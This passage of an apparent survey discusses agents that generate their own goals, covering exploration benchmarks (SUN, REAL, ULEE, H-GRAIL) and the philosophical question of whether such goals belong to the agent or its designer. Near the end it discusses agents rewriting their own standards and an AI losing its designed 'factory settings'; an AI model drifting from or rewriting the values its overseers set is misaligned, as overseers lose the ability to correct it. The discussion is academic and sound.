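with $s_{\text{sel}}$ the state in which it chose the goal. It then chooses from a new sample, as it does after reaching a goal. If the robot chose room C when its value was 0.4 and then took a wrong turn that lowered the value to 0.3, it would choose again. Sotirchos and colleagues have a switching rule for the opposite situation. When their agent comes across a state it has visited at most once, it may abandon its subgoal, although it then heads for the assigned task instead of a new subgoal.

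Yang and colleagues compared SUN with AdaGoal, DISCOVER and random exploration in grid worlds, standard control tasks, simulated mazes and a robot-arm task, with 20 runs of each. There was no assigned task, so they left out the part of DISCOVER that points towards a target. They measured coverage (the share of the goal space the agent had visited) and how evenly the agent spread its visits. Both measures range from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over all of training, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs.

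| Method | Coverage | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| SUN, adding novelty and reachability | 0.841 | 0.889 |
| SUN, reconsidering the goal at every step | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| SUN, one choice per episode | 0.825 | 0.882 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random exploration | 0.402 | 0.705 |

In the same environment, a SUN run had an 88% chance of achieving higher coverage than an AdaGoal run and an 85% chance of doing so against a DISCOVER run. The versions of SUN differ much less from each other than from AdaGoal and DISCOVER. Adding instead of multiplying lowered coverage by only 0.019, so the sum's failure in the four rooms is not typical of these tasks. Much of the gap between SUN and the other two methods may arise because all versions of SUN use visit counts, whereas AdaGoal and DISCOVER rely on disagreement between networks.

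In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the goals each method chose there help to explain the results. DISCOVER mostly chose goals near the start, AdaGoal chose distant ones from the outset, and SUN moved outwards gradually. The neural-network version of AdaGoal lacks the original rule's distance limit, which excluded goals out of reach. Its networks can keep disagreeing about an impossible goal until the agent has failed often enough for all of them to learn that it is impossible.

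Two of the grid worlds, which Yang and colleagues designed themselves, contained places the agent could not reach or could not leave. In those worlds, SUN chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as a version that used novelty alone. In the valley task, where every goal was reachable, novelty alone was enough. SUN's advantage should therefore be largest in environments with traps and closed-off areas, such as a warehouse where some doors lock behind the robot.

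Yang and colleagues expect SUN to work poorly with camera images, which rarely repeat. The score also doesn't count what the agent would see on the way, so a short trip to a slightly rarer state can score higher than a long one through unexplored rooms. Because candidate goals come from memory, the robot can't aim for a fifth room until it has wandered into it.

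## Testing what agents learn from goals they set themselves

A score on an assigned task shows whether an agent has learned that task, but an agent that sets its own goals has no such score. Its intrinsic reward is a poor substitute, because a reward for novelty falls when exploration is going well. Its success rate on its own goals is no better, since it can raise that rate by choosing easy goals, such as changing nothing.

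Coverage, the measure Yang and colleagues used to judge SUN, avoids both problems and allows a fair comparison between agents in the same environment. But it gives every state the same weight, whether or not it is useful. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang and Moerland, 2025) describes a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in all directions because its program rewarded varied skills. Rolling met that criterion but would have been of little use to a person who wanted the cheetah to run.

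### Free exploration, then a test

To measure how useful an agent's learning is, people have to give it tasks, and they usually wait until it has finished exploring. During this exploration, called the intrinsic phase, the agent has no tasks or extrinsic rewards. In the extrinsic phase that follows, people score it on tasks in the same environment. Baldassarre compares the two phases to childhood and adulthood.

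Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, write the aim of the first phase as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a|s,g,\theta)}\, R(g)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers the agent adjusts as it learns, such as the weights of its neural network, and $R(g)$ is the total reward it earns when it pursues goal $g$ in the test. The inner average is over individual attempts, whose results vary by chance, and the outer one is over goals drawn from a distribution $\tau$. The agent has to settle on $\theta$ before it sees any of those goals. It can rely only on the rooms, the objects and the physics staying the same.

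Suppose a warehouse robot can reach rooms A, B, C and D on 95%, 80%, 40% and 5% of attempts, while a second robot reaches every room on 60%. If the test picks each room equally often, the first robot averages 0.55 and the second scores higher with 0.60. If 70% of the test goals are in room A, 20% in B and 10% in C, the first robot scores higher, with 0.865. Whoever decides what counts as a possible task and how often each one comes up therefore defines success. Baldassarre and colleagues nevertheless call the average an objective measure, on the grounds that the test goals represent every task a user might set in that environment.

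### The REAL competition

*REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition based on this test. It ran online for six months, and six of its 75 subscribers became finalists. The organisers concluded that the competition was very hard.

Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, explain the set-up and enter programs of their own. A simulated robot arm stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. It explores for 15 million steps, about 21 hours of simulated time, and nobody puts the objects back when it knocks them away. It then faces 50 tasks. In each one it sees a target arrangement and has 50 seconds to recreate it. The score for a task is

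$$M_g = \sum_{o} e^{-c\,\lVert p_o^* - p_o \rVert},$$

where $p_o^*$ is the target position of object $o$ and $p_o$ its final position. The constant $c$ makes an error of 10 centimetres worth 0.25, so 5 centimetres is worth 0.5 and a perfect placement 1.

Their programs stored the results of mostly random actions and used them to plan during the test, so they show more about how hard the test is than about what self-generated goals contribute.

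| What the robot had to work with | Score after exploring | Score with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| One object, its position, a ready-made pushing movement | 0.216 | 0.021 |
| One object, camera images, the pushing movement | 0.222 | 0.021 |
| One object, camera images, direct control of its joints | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| Two objects, camera images, the pushing movement | 0.095 | 0.060 |

A robot that always left its one object 11 centimetres from the target would score about 0.22. With two objects the maximum score is 2 instead of 1, so performance drops more than the score does.

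The choice of test goals also mattered here. The highest overall score on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page, which lists submissions to the first competition, is 0.235. That entry scored 0.352 on the simplest class of goals, 0.330 on the next and 0.021 on the hardest, where objects can have any orientation and can touch. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three. Of the 50 tasks in *REAL-X*, 25 are from the simplest class, 15 from the middle one and 10 from the hardest. Weighted in those proportions, the same scores would average 0.28.

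### When more exploration helps

Cartoni and colleagues also tried to make exploration more productive. They trained a network to predict whether a proposed action would move anything, and the robot skipped actions that seemed likely to miss. By the end it was hitting the object on about half its actions, up from one in six. But when the robot used images and the pushing movement, its score rose only from 0.222 to 0.234. It already had plenty of pushes to plan with, and pushing a can along the table could not get it onto the shelf.

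*URLB* (2021), a benchmark on which agents explored for up to 2 million steps and then trained on a task for 100,000, found that many methods did worse on the task after longer exploration. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) offers a plausible reason. An agent can visit many states over the whole of its training even if its policy at any one time keeps to a small area, and the later task starts from the final policy. The paper's method, ROVER, trains the final policy to range widely. Agents that started from this policy learned a later task faster than agents from four other exploration methods and an agent trained from scratch. The ROVER agent often came across the task's goal while exploring. So coverage can be useful, provided that the final policy still has it and the task lies somewhere the agent tends to go.

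### Self-selected goals against an assigned reward

A tougher test compares an agent that sets its own goals with one trained on the task from the start. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) makes this comparison in three small environments. The self-directed agent trained without the environments' rewards. It chose states to reach at random, by novelty or by intermediate success rate, and learned with hindsight relabelling. The other agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, trained on the real reward. To test the self-directed agent, the researchers gave it the task's target as its goal.

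In Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 squares, the self-directed agent found the best route slightly sooner than the DQN, regardless of how it chose goals. It also fell off the cliff more often early in training, because it never saw the 100-point penalty. A test that scores only the second phase leaves out those falls, which would matter with a real robot.

In Frozen Lake, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The self-directed agent took two to three times as long as the DQN to reach a similar reward, and both fell short of the best possible average of about 0.7. Choosing goals with an intermediate success rate worked worst. Even a perfect player reaches some squares only part of the time, so the agent kept choosing those squares as goals.

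The third environment was a valley with an easy hill worth 10 points and a steep one worth 500. The self-directed agent occasionally reached the top of the steep hill but did not retain the ability. The DQN reached it in two of eight runs, and in one of those it learned to do so more consistently. The self-directed agent struggled partly because each of its goals specified both a position and a speed. The task accepted any speed at the top, so the agent's goals were harder to achieve than the task required.

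These environments are small, each method was run four to eight times, and the self-directed agent clearly kept up with the DQN only in the simplest one. But the agent was learning to reach every state it could, while the DQN had to learn only one task.

### A steady average over unsteady goals

In Frozen Lake and the valley, the agent's average success across many goals rose or stabilized while its success on individual goals swung widely. Both can happen at once. Suppose a robot has 100 goals and can reach about 60 of them at every check, but a different 60 each time. The average stays at about 60%, but each goal fails at about 40% of checks. If the number later rises to 70, the average has improved, but each goal still fails at about 30% of checks.

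One likely cause is that a single network serves all the goals, so an update that improves the route to one room can worsen the route to another. An agent with one assigned task would lose reward at once and correct the damage, but an agent that values all its goals equally might not return to the affected goal for a long time. Åström and colleagues leave the cause open. Chance could explain some of the swings in Frozen Lake, but the valley has no randomness, so they suspect forgetting or some other instability in training.

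Because the two-phase formula averages over goals, an agent can score well and still fail on the only goal a user cares about, which makes the average the wrong measure for that user.

### Pre-training for unknown tasks

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) reports results for the hardest tasks as well as the average. Its method, ULEE, prepares an agent for tasks that come without a description of the goal. The agent gets a series of episodes in the same world and has to work out the goal from the rewards.

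ULEE trains two policies with opposing interests. A goal-search policy explores each new world and earns more for reaching states that the main policy would find difficult to achieve. The program then picks one of those states as a goal for the main policy to practise. The difficulty of a goal is

$$d(g) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{successes in the last } K \text{ episodes}}{K}\right],$$

with $K = 5$ in the experiments. A goal that the main policy misses in every early episode but can expect to achieve in four of the last five has a difficulty of 0.2. Early failures don't count, since the policy is supposed to learn from them. The program keeps goals with difficulties between 0.1 and 0.9, and uses a network to predict the difficulty of goals nobody has tried yet.

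Pappalardo tested this in grid worlds of 13 by 13 squares where objects can change according to hidden rules, for instance when the agent picks one up. Pappalardo reserved 100,000 of a million combinations of task, rules and objects for testing. Within 20 episodes, the agent reached more than twice as many test goals as one acting at random or one pre-trained with DIAYN, the method that rewards distinguishable skills. Its average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes in the same world. But on two of the three sets of worlds, its return was zero on 60% of the tasks. The training and test worlds also came from the same generator, so the test tasks were new combinations of familiar kinds of objects and rules.

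The designer's influence shows up in what counted as a goal. In one version, a goal specified how many objects of each kind should be in the world. In another, it specified the exact layout of the world and the agent's position. Pappalardo then tried both versions on a separate set of standard tasks:

| Task | Random actions | Goals as object counts | Goals as exact layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a locked door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
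| Open it and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Cross it from a random start | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last two rows are uncertain because results varied a lot over only four runs, but the gap on the door tasks is far too large to be due to that variation. Opening a door changes the count of closed doors, but walking across an empty room changes no count, so an agent that practises only object counts never has the goal of reaching a particular place.

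Pre-training took 5 billion steps, plus another 25% for the goal-search policy, although it could run on a single graphics card. Pappalardo then trained agents on a fixed set of 2,048 test tasks for a billion steps, and those that started from ULEE stayed ahead of those that started from scratch throughout. That comparison doesn't count pre-training, which took several times as many steps as the training it improves. The method therefore makes much more sense if people will reuse the agent for many tasks than if they need it for only one.

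### Skill sequences on a real robot

GRAIL, a robot-learning system from 2016, turns discoveries into skills more directly. According to *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019), it stores interesting events as goals, trains a separate skill for each, and practises the skills that are improving fastest. Its designers built in the rule that an event is interesting if it changes the camera image.

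*A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) extended it to goals that depend on each other. The new version, H-GRAIL, makes choices at four levels. It decides whether to look for new goals or practise known ones, picks a goal, picks the subgoals that have to come first, and then moves the arm. To look for new goals, it uses its existing skills to set up situations that have led to discoveries before, and explores from there. For example, a robot that is already holding a cylinder can discover that the cylinder fits in a box, which an empty-handed robot would rarely find by chance.

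The researchers ran H-GRAIL ten times on a robot arm at a table. Over a whole run, it could discover six goals: pressing each of three buttons, grabbing a cylinder, and placing the cylinder in a square or a round box. Each run had 1,500 rounds of up to eight attempts. Halfway through each run, the researchers removed one button and added the round box, so one goal became impossible and another became possible. H-GRAIL learned faster and adapted better than a version that found goals only by accident and a version that could not choose where to start exploring. It also found the two box goals much earlier than either version.

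This is good evidence that a robot can use old skills to find new goals, but weaker evidence of usefulness, because the test used the same six goals that the robot could discover. The robot also received the distances to the objects and the state of each button directly, so it didn't have to learn what an object was, whereas the arm in the REAL competition did when it worked from images.

### Small laboratories and rich environments

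If a table offers only six possible goals, a robot that learns everything it can will learn whatever its user asks for. Baldassarre and colleagues argue that most experiments on open-ended learning benefit from having so few goals. If the robot has time to master six goals and the user is equally likely to ask for any of 600, the chance that it has practised the right one is 1%. Real rooms offer far more than 600 goals. Ten objects that can each be in any of ten places have 10 billion arrangements, and a robot drawn to novelty can keep producing new ones for as long as it runs. *COLLIE* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that learn varied skills without regard to what people want, calling them inefficient in vast and complex state spaces.

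This seems to happen quickly in the REAL results, where exploration raised the score to about ten times the random level with one object but only 1.6 times with two. Cartoni and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller with two objects because the robot rarely saw the same arrangement twice and because one object could knock into the other, but they did not test which mattered more.

The 1% figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because skills carry over. A robot that can put a can on the left of the table has learned most of what it needs to put it on the right, and ULEE's agent succeeded at some tasks it had never practised. People also ask for a small and fairly predictable set of things, which helps a robot if its goal-generating rule happens to produce similar goals, but not if it has spent the night practising rolling in all directions. None of these experiments measured how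 often a robot's own goals match users' requests in a cluttered home or a working warehouse. H-GRAIL ran on a physical robot, but the researchers had chosen every object on its table.

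## In what sense a self-generated goal is the agent's own

In robotics, autonomy came to mean that a machine performs its tasks independently, as Haselager explains in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005). Philosophers use the word for the capacity to choose one's own goals. Totschnig calls this full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) and traces it to Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous being gives itself the law. A self-driving car is autonomous only in the roboticists' sense, because it chooses the route but a passenger chooses the destination.

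It is harder to say whose goal a warehouse robot is pursuing when it heads for room C on a night when nobody has given it a task. No person chose room C, but people wrote the program that selected it, decided what the robot's state would contain, and built the room. Whether the goal is the robot's own depends on which of those contributions counts as setting the objective.

### The layers of an objective

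The goal-generating rule is the whole procedure by which an agent produces its goals. It helps to separate the state representation from the rest of the rule, because different people often control them. Let $\phi$ be the representation, $G$ the rest of the rule, and $h_t$ everything the agent has encountered up to time $t$. Apart from random draws, the goal of the moment is then

$$g_t = G(\phi(h_t)).$$

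The building does not appear in this formula. It affects the goal only through the history, because the program has no other information.

| Layer | In the warehouse | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-generating rule | Multiply novelty by reachability and pick the highest score | The programmer |
| State representation | The robot's position in metres | The programmer, or whoever trained the encoder |
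| Environment | Rooms, doors, shelves and locks | The building's owner and staff |
| History | Which squares the robot has entered, and how often | The robot's earlier choices, the staff, and chance |
| Goal of the moment | Room C | The program, using everything above |

"The designer" is often several people. Rafati and Noelle chose K = 4 for their four-room test, but the object detector in GRIMGEP came from other researchers. History is the only layer that the robot's own choices help to shape, since the room it chooses tonight changes the visit counts it will use to choose tomorrow. Two robots with the same program and the same dock can therefore end up with different goals. If one happens to slip through a hatch on its first night, it can aim for a place the other may not find for months.

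### Two warehouses and two sensors

Suppose the same program runs in two warehouses that differ only in the position of one door. In the first, doors connect room A, which has the dock, to B, B to C, and C to D. In the second, a builder has bricked up the door between A and B and cut one between A and D. The rooms are the same size and the floor plan is symmetrical, so B and D swap places in the robot's experience. After practising going to room C, the robot moves on to room D in the first warehouse and to room B in the second.

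The programmer gave both robots the same rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why one aims for D and the other for B. The builder made that difference, perhaps without knowing that the building would ever contain a robot, but it would be odd to conclude that the builder sets the robot's goals. The door leads to a particular goal only in combination with a particular rule. Given the same door, a robot that maximised empowerment would look for the best junction.

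Two robots could follow the same rule in the same building but have different state representations. The first robot's state is its position, and the second's is the loudness its microphone records. A compressor in room C makes the loudest noise in the warehouse. Both robots might end up beside it, the first because it has rarely been at that spot and the second because it has rarely recorded that level of noise. Someone who watched them for a single night could not tell their goals apart. If the staff turned the compressor off, the first robot would still go to room C, but the second would have to look for noise elsewhere.

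By choosing the sensor, the programmer decided what kind of thing each robot could aim at, but not which place or which noise.

### The argument that the designer sets the objectives

There is a short argument against calling such goals the agent's own:

1. Whoever fixes the criterion for ranking outcomes sets the objective.
2. The designer fixes the goal-generating rule, which contains that criterion.
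3. Therefore the designer sets the objective, whatever goals the agent generates.

Totschnig makes a similar point in a footnote about a 2004 model by Witkowski and Stathis. They held that an autonomous agent must set its own agenda of goals, but their agent chose its goals according to a preference ordering it had from the start. Totschnig concludes that the agent chose only its subordinate goals. By the same reasoning, rooms C and D are only subordinate goals for the warehouse robot, which pursues them to get a high score for novelty and reachability.

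*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) supports the premise about ranking. It argues that an agent cannot get goals from unsupervised learning alone, which finds patterns in data without any reward, because the statistics of a signal do not show what is desirable. K-means can divide the warehouse into four rooms, but it gives the agent no reason to go to any of them. That reason comes from the novelty score, which the programmer supplied.

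The obvious objection is that the rule leaves the goals open. An editor who tells a reporter to write about the most surprising event of the week has set a criterion but has not chosen the story. Calling both the criterion and the goal "the objective" would be misleading, because the argument then switches between them unnoticed. The designer sets the criterion that the robot applies every night, but that does not mean the designer also sets the goal of the moment, which depends on doors, hatches and past trips as well.

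How much this matters depends on how many goals the rule leaves open. H-GRAIL's robot had six things to do at its table, so the researchers who set them up came close to choosing its goals. The programmer of a warehouse robot has much less influence over any particular goal.

Whether the designer can foresee a goal is a poor test of whether it is the agent's own, although it matters for deciding who is to blame. Nobody can foresee the result of a fair lottery machine, yet the winning number is not the machine's own choice. Foreseeing a goal also would not make it any less the robot's own. If the programmer ran an exact copy of the robot in an exact simulation of the warehouse and learned in advance that it would choose room C, the real robot would still make the same calculation from the same history.

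When an agent draws its goals from a learned representation, the designer may not know what the agent can aim for. For example, nobody planned for the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* to have the goal of picking up a key with exactly one life left. The designer still controls the goal space indirectly, by choosing the task and data used to train the encoder.

### Why evolution does not own human goals

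The comparison with evolution is a stronger objection to the designer argument. Natural selection gave people hunger, curiosity and a desire for approval, but nobody thinks a student's doctorate is evolution's goal. People are not born wanting a doctorate or Instagram followers, two examples from the forum post *Creating Complex Goals*. They acquire these goals through experience, guided by drives they did not choose. If unchosen drives do not make these goals someone else's, a novelty measure supplied by a programmer should not make a robot's goals the programmer's.

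A goal can be a person's own even if someone else chose her drives for a purpose. Suppose parents selected an embryo for curiosity because they wanted a scientist in the family. If their daughter grew up to study beetles, that would still be her goal. One reply is that evolution has no purposes, so only the student could own her goal, whereas a programmer writes the rule to serve a purpose. This explains why nobody credits evolution with the goal, but it doesn't explain why the goal belongs to the student.

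Two other differences seem more important. The programmer can change the warehouse robot's rule by editing a line of code, whereas natural selection does not change a living person's drives. The student can also ask whether her curiosity is worth following and decide it isn't, while the robot has no procedure for evaluating whether novelty is worth pursuing.

If those are the differences that count, the robot's claim to its goals is weaker mainly because it cannot examine its criterion and someone else can replace that criterion at any time. The designer argument focuses on the criterion's outside origin, which matters much less because everyone's first drives also came from outside.

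### Goals that come from motivations

The best case for calling the goals the agent's own begins with the point that some agents must generate goals before others can adopt them. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an agent so broadly that a coffee cup is one while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's goal. An empty cup that serves nobody is merely an object. Most agents get their goals from other agents, as the cup does, but if every agent did, no goal would ever start. Luck and d'Inverno call the agents that generate their own goals autonomous.

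Such agents generate goals from motivations, which do not describe any particular outcome. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno describe a robot in a car factory with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tyres, but it can replace them with the goal of recharging if its power runs low, or generate the goal of pausing if it is about to overheat. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings instead of having someone impose them.

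The example weakens their case somewhat, because they define the robot's achievement motivation as fitting tyres to cars, which is the factory's task. By this standard, a robot that works out subgoals for delivering parcels would also be autonomous if its designer called parcel delivery a motivation. A preference for novelty is a better example because it does not restate a task that someone has assigned. The programmer may hope that it leads to useful skills, but it does not specify which ones.

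Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, separate the ability to generate goals from independence. Independence comes in degrees, and a robot that needs a person to open a door has less of it. But the robot may still have generated the goal of reaching the next room itself. They treat motivations as innate, so it is no objection to their account that a designer supplied the robot's motivations, as long as no one supplied the goal.

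In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from someone in particular, and distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. In slides from a later talk, Castelfranchi (2011) adds that autonomy is relative to a goal and a context, and that full autonomy requires an agent to have its own goals, not just freedom in carrying out goals.

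This distinction resolves much of the disagreement about the warehouse robot. The robot is autonomous from its manager in choosing a room, because the manager has no part in the choice, but it is not autonomous from its programmer in preferring unfamiliar rooms. It could lose its autonomy from the manager without any change to its program, for instance if the manager locked every door except the one to room B.

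The autotelic view is right that the goal depends on the robot's own experience and guides its actions. To explain why this robot is heading for room C, one has to look at its visit counts, and no document from the programmer or manager would help. A 2026 paper, *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, proposes an even more modest sense of having a goal, called synthetic teleology. A system has a goal only to the extent that it keeps adjusting its operations to bring results into line with expectations. This is a reason to say that the robot has a goal, but it doesn't show where the goal came from, since a robot heading for a shelf that the manager typed in would also qualify.

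### Goals as descriptions of rewards

Rolf and Asada reverse the usual order, in which an agent has a goal and earns a reward for reaching it. They start with a reward and extract goals from it, by a method they call latent goal analysis. Suppose the agent observes a context $c$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(c,a)$. They look for functions that satisfy

$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c) - f(a) \rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a).$$

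The function $h$ turns the context into a goal and $f$ turns the action into an outcome, so the squared distance measures how far the outcome is from the goal. The terms $e_c$ and $e_a$ account for the parts of the reward that depend only on the context or only on the action. Rolf and Asada prove that such functions can represent any continuous reward to any desired accuracy. The proof concerns a single step, but it also works for a value function that includes expected future rewards.

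A small example shows what this result means. Let $c$ be 1 if a shelf is to the robot's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let $a$ run from −1 for steering hard left to 1 for steering hard right. The reward is $2ca$, so the robot earns 2 for turning sharply towards the shelf and −2 for turning sharply away. One description is

$$2ca = -(c-a)^2 + c^2 + a^2.$$

The goal is $c$, the outcome is $a$, and the robot achieves its goal by turning as sharply as it can. Another description of the same reward is

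$$2ca = -\left(2c-\tfrac{a}{2}\right)^2 + 4c^2 + \tfrac{a^2}{4}.$$

Now the goal is 2 or −2, but the outcome can never be more than 0.5 from zero, so the robot always falls short. It still gets the same reward for each action as before.

There are infinitely many such descriptions. Rolf and Asada choose the one that makes the leftover terms as small as possible, so that distance from the goal accounts for as much of the reward as it can. In this example, their criterion selects the description in which the robot succeeds. This convention is sensible, but the reward does not determine which description gives the robot's true goal.

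The result can support the autotelic view, because it allows goals to emerge from a reward that doesn't specify any. In one of Rolf and Asada's experiments, the reward depended only on visual saliency, which is how much something stands out from its surroundings. The agent had no separate reward for reaching, but it learned to represent objects as goals to reach for and to detect its own hand as the thing to compare with them.

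On balance, though, the result supports the designer argument more. Rolf and Asada hold that goals describe a desire that a reward or value system has already determined. Their method also works for any continuous reward, whether a manager assigns it or the agent computes it, so finding goals in an agent's reward cannot show that the goals are the agent's own.

### Standards that come from the agent's own organisation

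Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, sets a much higher standard. It holds that an organism perceives and thinks by actively engaging with its surroundings, which matter to it because it has to keep itself alive. Rafiee and Sutton restated this view for AI in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards for that evaluation come from the agent.

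A program that learns from labelled pictures neither monitors itself nor sets its own standard, since it can tell whether it was right only by checking a person's label. A control system that holds a motor at a set speed monitors itself, but someone else sets the speed. A reinforcement-learning agent can judge a whole course of behaviour by its later consequences, but its standard is still a reward function from outside. Rafiee and Sutton see intrinsic motivation and methods such as hindsight relabelling as steps towards agents having their own standards. They conclude that full autonomy has not yet been achieved, because these standards still do not arise from the agent's own organisation.

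A living cell makes the membrane and molecules that keep it alive, and if it stops, there is no longer a cell. Because of this organisation, things can go well or badly for the cell without anyone having set a standard. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) defines autonomy as operational closure, which roughly means that a system's processes depend on and sustain one another, and derives norms from this closure. Haselager similarly suggests that a robot's goals are its own if they come from its body's continuing effort to stay stable.

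Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition counts a reward for novelty as intrinsic, but not a reward for a full battery. On the enactive view, however, keeping the battery charged is closer to being the robot's own concern, because the robot stops working without power but can ignore novelty without consequence. Even the battery may not qualify if staff recharge the robot every morning, since running out of power would then only stop it for a few hours.

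The enactive view identifies something the warehouse robot lacks, and it explains why a line of code that rewards novelty seems so different from a hungry animal's interest in food. But it is less clear that a goal must have anything to do with survival to be the agent's own. People climb dangerous mountains and work until they are ill, and the goals they pursue in doing so are as much their own as eating lunch. An enactivist can reply that only a being with something to lose could have such goals at all, but this makes self-maintenance a condition for having goals and does not explain which goals are one's own.

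It is also hard to test. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether an artificial agent's self-maintenance would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned skills, and they leave the answer to future work. The answer matters because a robot that maintained its skills would have a reason to practise old routes, while one that maintained its hardware might do best to stay at the dock.

### Agents that change their own standards

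The robot might also be able to rewrite its novelty measure. Suppose it currently counts new floor squares and is considering counting new trolley positions instead. Tonight it will find 20 new squares if it keeps its current measure, or 5 new squares and 30 new trolley positions if it switches.

The decision depends on how the program compares the measures. If it uses the present measure, switching would reduce the total from 20 to 5, so the robot keeps that measure. If it compares the score each measure would give, the robot switches, because 30 is more than 20, but a measure that counted every state as new would score higher than either. Somebody has to write the rule for comparing measures, and if the robot can rewrite that rule too, it needs another rule for doing so. The designer argument applies again at each level.

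Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that a rational agent will not change its final goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve that goal. Totschnig calls this the finality argument, and a program that judges every change by its current standard illustrates it. If they are right, the designer's initial choice of goal is permanent.

Totschnig objects that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second, so its meaning depends on the physics behind those terms. Someone told to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, would have to decide what the order now meant. An agent that keeps learning may likewise reinterpret its goal until it does something its designers never intended, even though the goal's wording stays the same.

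The meaning of an agent's goal could already shift on a small scale without anyone editing the goal. If a robot stores a goal as a list of numbers from an encoder and the encoder keeps training, the same numbers may stand for the middle of room D in March and its doorway in June. The robot then goes somewhere else, although nobody has changed the numbers. This is a weak kind of autonomy, because the robot didn't decide on the change, just as a ruler that expands in the heat doesn't choose a new length for the metre.

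Totschnig also argues that an agent with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need justification, and would then adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but it assumes that an agent that understands a justification will also act on it. A person can understand why a religion forbids a certain food and still eat it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a reply from computer science, distinguishes a fixed quantity that a program can measure from goals in a more abstract sense. A robot might come to understand the abstract purpose of exploration while its actions continued to follow the measured quantity.

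Campolo, in *Free agents*, tries to design an agent whose reasoning affects what it pursues. The agent has a model of the world, an evaluation that assigns a value to each state, and "mental actions" that move and change information in an internal workspace. It learns to use these actions much as it learns to move, and sequences of them amount to reasoning. The designer chooses the initial evaluation, but the agent later updates it by reasoning. For Campolo, an agent that only optimises a designer's metric has no understanding of good and bad, however well it behaves.

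Campolo illustrates the mechanism with a robot whose programmers give it some rules for acting and, for fun, a rule that makes it believe yellow is the most important colour. At first the belief has no effect. But the robot also has a process that looks for conflicts between its actions and its beliefs about value, and replaces the conflicting actions. Eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones, against its original rules. In a free agent, beliefs about value would come from reasoning the agent had learned, instead of from a rule its programmers added for fun.

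Campolo presents this as a sketch, without code or experiments, and concedes that the agent would not be "100% free", because it did not learn the mechanism that makes it act on its beliefs. The agent might also never learn to reason if its environment were too simple for reasoning to help. A half-empty warehouse could be such an environment, and the robot would then keep its original evaluation.

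The strongest point in favour of free agents is that they would change for reasons, which gives them a better claim to their goals than unpredictability alone would. It also means they could question a drive, which the student can do and the warehouse robot can't. The designer would still have decided that the agents' conclusions about value should affect their behaviour, but would not have chosen those conclusions.

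In that case, the premise that the designer fixes the rule for generating goals would be true only of the rule the agent started with. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, expects that an AI system with general intelligence could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour over a long life of learning, either gradually or by deliberate choice. If all those settings were gone, the designer would still be responsible for the agent's existence but could hardly claim to have set its current goals. None of the agents in the experiments so far comes close to this. They learn new goals, routes and features, but the procedure that turns experience into goals stays as their programmers wrote it.

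### Authorship and responsibility

Even if a goal is an agent's own, someone else may be responsible for the results. A dog that breaks greenhouse glass while chasing a cat is pursuing its own goal, but its owner should pay for the damage. Responsibility depends on who could have foreseen and prevented the result, and on who can give reasons, accept blame and put things right. The warehouse robot can do none of these, whatever the origin of its goals.

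Although the programmer could not have predicted room C specifically, they could have foreseen that a robot drawn to unfamiliar places would eventually enter any room with an open door. That is enough to create a duty to warn the warehouse or build in limits. The manager could have locked a room full of glass. Each is responsible for what they controlled, even though the robot chose the room itself.

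The question of who sets an AI system's objectives has also come up in policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines "AI system" to help governments use the same terms in law. Its definition originally referred to "human-defined objectives", but in 2023 member countries removed "human-defined" and wrote "explicit or implicit objectives" instead. According to an explanation on the OECD's website, objectives are explicit if a developer programs them directly. They can be implicit when they are contained in rules a person has specified, or when the system can learn new objectives. The explanation carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's.

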